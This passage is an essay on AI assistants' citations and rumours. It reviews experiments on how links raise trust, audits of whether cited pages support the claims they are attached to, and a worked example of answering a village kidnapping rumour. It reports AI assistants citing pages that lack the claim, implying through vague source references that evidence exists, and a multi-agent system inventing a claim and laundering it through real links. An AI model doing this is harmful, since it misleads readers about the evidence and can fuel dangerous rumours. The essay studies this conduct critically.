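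Such a reply would do little to stop people who are already beating someone. It might give the few who hesitate, as some did at Rainpada, something to suggest to the others, but it would help only if someone answered the phone.

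## Cited sources and the trust they produce

An assistant can cite a web page to support its verdict. Readers who open the page can judge the answer for themselves. Others may trust the answer more just because it has a link, and that extra trust is unwarranted if the page does not contain the claim.

### Two experiments on links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed American adults Google's AI search summaries for nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime. One group of 785 people saw the summaries with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each summary on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness.

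Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects were small, but they were larger among people without a college degree.

The researchers also spoiled one link in some of the answers. For five questions the spoiled link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. They left out the other two questions because Google's answers to them already contained errors. One answer, on how governments fight inflation, cited an article about fighting deflation. Trust was 0.02 points lower when a link was spoiled, a difference that could have been due to chance.

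Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are wrong, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They included only one bad link per answer, so a participant who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong. Their results are also consistent with the bad link lowering trust by about 0.05 points, half of what the links had added. Still, participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, and Li and Aral found no sign that these participants noticed the bad ones.

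In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer was up to three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when hovered over. The researchers found the cited pages by searching Google for the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used any of them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses were picked at random from those for other participants' questions.

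Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, a difference that may be due to chance.

Answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower on average. This gap more likely arose because the people who received them happened to be somewhat harsher raters than because they noticed the citations were random. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, and those who did not check saw the same citation numbers wherever the links led. Checking would have had to lower a rating by nearly three points each time to produce the average gap. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the differences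 look more certain than they are.

When people checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for an answer with no citation. People who checked citations of either kind tended to trust the answers less, but this may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Seeing an irrelevant address did not noticeably lower trust in later answers.

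Neither experiment measured whether participants trusted the linked sources. Li and Aral's study offers one hint that this matters, as links raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans, perhaps because the two groups trust different publishers.

### How often people open the sources

In 27 of the markets in its 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people how often they click through to the original news source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so the share among chatbot news users is about 44%, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding in both figures.

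This survey figure looks much higher than the 10% of answers that participants checked in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who checks one answer in ten may still consider that often, and 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Survey respondents may also exaggerate how careful they are, and people who use chatbots for news follow the news unusually closely.

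People who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Fewer of them want more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search). They therefore click more often out of doubt, which suggests that links help some of the people who need them.

AI assistants' answers often don't link to a source. Wack and Warren found that most of Grok's answers referred only vaguely to reports or searches, and another 9.8% gave no evidence at all. The vague references may do more harm than giving no evidence, because they suggest that evidence exists.

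Grok is not unusual in this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges with AI assistants and found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to an authority or source, while 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals made many mistakes, but even allowing for them, there were between 10 and 20 appeals for every address. Users may have seen more links than the records show, because some may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

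Assistants also retrieve far more pages than they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Grok cited 1.8% of the pages its searches returned, and DeepSeek 34.1%. When the researchers tested Grok 4.3 through its developer API, it cited 25.5%, so the rate depends heavily on the model and its settings.

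### Do the cited pages support the answers?

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and examined the AI summaries above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They used software to compare each cited statement with the pages cited for it, and it found support for 47.1% of the statements. The software was stricter than human readers. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Of all the statements in the summaries, 20.8% were factual claims without any citation.

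In one case, a mother asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

Other audits have found fewer unsupported claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes one by Xu and colleagues in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. Agnoli and colleagues point out that those questions were simpler and that a different AI model judged the answers, so the difference between the two results is not evidence that Google's summaries got worse. Neither result is a good estimate of how often claims in answers about rumours lack support.

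Some of the difference also depends on what counts as support. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Many other claims had support in a page cited elsewhere in the answer or in one the assistant had found but not cited. The researchers found no support anywhere in the search results for at least 15–20% of claims. The assistants invented only 1–2% of the links.

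Most bad citations link to real pages that do not contain the claim. A reader who opens the link and sees a respectable website still has to find the relevant passage to check the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces how this can happen in a system of several AI agents. The agent that searched the web invented a claim, a second agent copied it into its notes, and a third put it in the final report with links to real articles that did not mention it.

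News answers have similar problems. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the assistants misrepresented news in every language. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. The companies have since replaced those models, so current figures may be lower.

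A citation can fail to match its claim because a model does not always take the claim from the page it cites. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation did not depend on whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. The model could therefore, on its own, attach a plausible page to an answer that came from somewhere else, as Ding and colleagues did deliberately.

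Agnoli and colleagues also scored the summaries against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Summaries whose statements matched their sources well did not score higher than the rest. Summaries without citations averaged 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations averaged 39.2%. On these questions, readers could not judge an answer's quality by whether it had citations, so any trust the citations added was unwarranted. Most points were lost for omissions, so this comparison is weaker evidence about outright errors.

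Unsupported claims are probably more dangerous in answers about rumours than in answers about health. A model may have learned correct medical advice in training, so its answer can be right even if it cites the wrong page. But its training cannot cover whether a child disappeared yesterday, so if no page supports the answer, it is probably a guess.

### When good sources are scarce or distrusted

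Readers who distrust the police may reject an accurate citation to a police statement, and there may be little else to cite in their language. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries gave for questions about mental health. The typical English answer had 10 to 12 citations, and answers in other languages had nine on average. The English average was 18, but a few ChatGPT answers with enormous numbers of citations raised it. But many organisations publish on mental health, while a rumour about one village may have no reliable page in any language.

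A search may find only social media posts. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received from their search tools, while neither site appeared in Claude's. Posts that only repeat a rumour are not evidence for it, even if an assistant cites several, because ten posts that copy the same voice message are still one source.

People can also publish pages in the hope that assistants will find them. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported that such material was reaching chatbot answers. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots avoided falsehoods better than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checks of those stories had already been published, whereas an assistant may find nothing that contradicts a false page about a local kidnapping.

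### One rumour and three cited answers

Suppose a message in a village WhatsApp group claims that blanket sellers took a girl from class 3 of the primary school on Tuesday, and that the police are covering it up. It comes with a photograph of a girl crying in a van. Suppose also that no child is missing, and the photograph is from a foreign television drama.

An assistant could cite one authority:

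> The district police say that nobody has reported a child missing from your village. They published this at 4 pm on Tuesday. (Link to the statement)

This is short, clear and easy to pass on, and it may be enough for someone who trusts the police. But the rumour already includes the claim that the police are covering something up, so a reader who believes it could even take their denial as confirmation.

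The assistant could instead cite several sources with opposed interests:

> Every girl in class 3 is safe, according to the head teacher, who called the register on Wednesday morning. A local councillor who is suing the police over another case visited the school and found the same. The police also say that no child is missing. (Links to all three statements)

The councillor's statement is valuable because a cover-up would help the councillor's case against the police. A denial is stronger evidence the less likely its source would be to make it if the rumour were true. Let *r* be the probability a reader gives the rumour beforehand, *m* the chance that the source would deny it if it were true, and *n* the chance that the source would deny it if it were false. After the denial, the probability that the rumour is true is:

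(m × r) / [m × r + n × (1 − r)]

Suppose a distrustful reader starts at 50% and thinks the police would often deny a real kidnapping, while the councillor almost never would. These numbers are invented:

| Who denies the rumour | Chance of denial if it is true | Chance of denial if it is false | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Councillor | 5% | 90% | 5% |
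| Both, after checking separately | 3% | 81% | 4% |

The police statement barely changes this reader's belief, whether cited alone or with the councillor's. That belief depends on who the sources are and whether they checked for themselves. If the councillor had only repeated the police statement, the reader's belief should have stayed at 40%.

An assistant would need to know local politics well to choose such sources. Two politicians who disagree about the police may share a prejudice against travelling traders, and their agreement that the sellers are dangerous would then be weak evidence. A false answer of this kind would also be especially harmful, because a reader who would dismiss an invented police statement might believe one attributed to the councillor. The assistant should therefore leave out any statement it cannot match to a page.

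A third possibility is to give evidence that the reader can check:

> The photograph does not show your village. If you enlarge the top left corner, you can see a shop sign in Portuguese. The same scene appears 12 minutes into this episode of a Brazilian drama from 2021 (link to the scene). Knowing where the picture came from does not tell you whether a child is missing, but the class 3 teacher can say whether every girl is safe. Nothing found so far links the blanket sellers to a kidnapping.

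Here the reader doesn't need to trust the police or the assistant about the photograph. The details also make the assistant's mistakes easier to catch. When Grok misidentified the fire in Philadelphia, its answer mentioned the American doughnut shop's sign, which an attentive reader could have used to reject the answer.

This check establishes only where the picture came from, as did tracing the Rainpada video to Syria. The assistant has to explain that limit, because readers may otherwise conclude that every child is safe. The check also requires more of people, some of whom cannot read the sign or afford the data to watch the video.

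Putting the evidence in the answer would help, since many people will not open a link. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite research in which people often ignored clickable sources, and other research in which people engaged more with evidence they could expand within the answer. For the school register, the assistant could quote the head teacher's exact words and give the time.

Models often have suitable quotations but do not use them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The quotes Claude Opus 5 chose fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When another AI searched the passages Claude had already read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. Developers could therefore improve many answers without finding new sources, though this would not help when nobody has published anything about a rumour.

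For a reader who distrusts the police, the best answer would probably begin with the photograph and then give the head teacher's and councillor's accounts. The police statement could come last, for readers in the same group chat who do trust the police. Including it carries some risk, because a suspicious reader might decide that the head teacher, the councillor and the police are working together.

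An experiment could compare the three answers among people with different levels of trust in the police. It would need false versions of each as well as true ones, including a misread shop sign and an invented statement from the councillor. Otherwise, researchers might choose an answer that is just as convincing when it is wrong.
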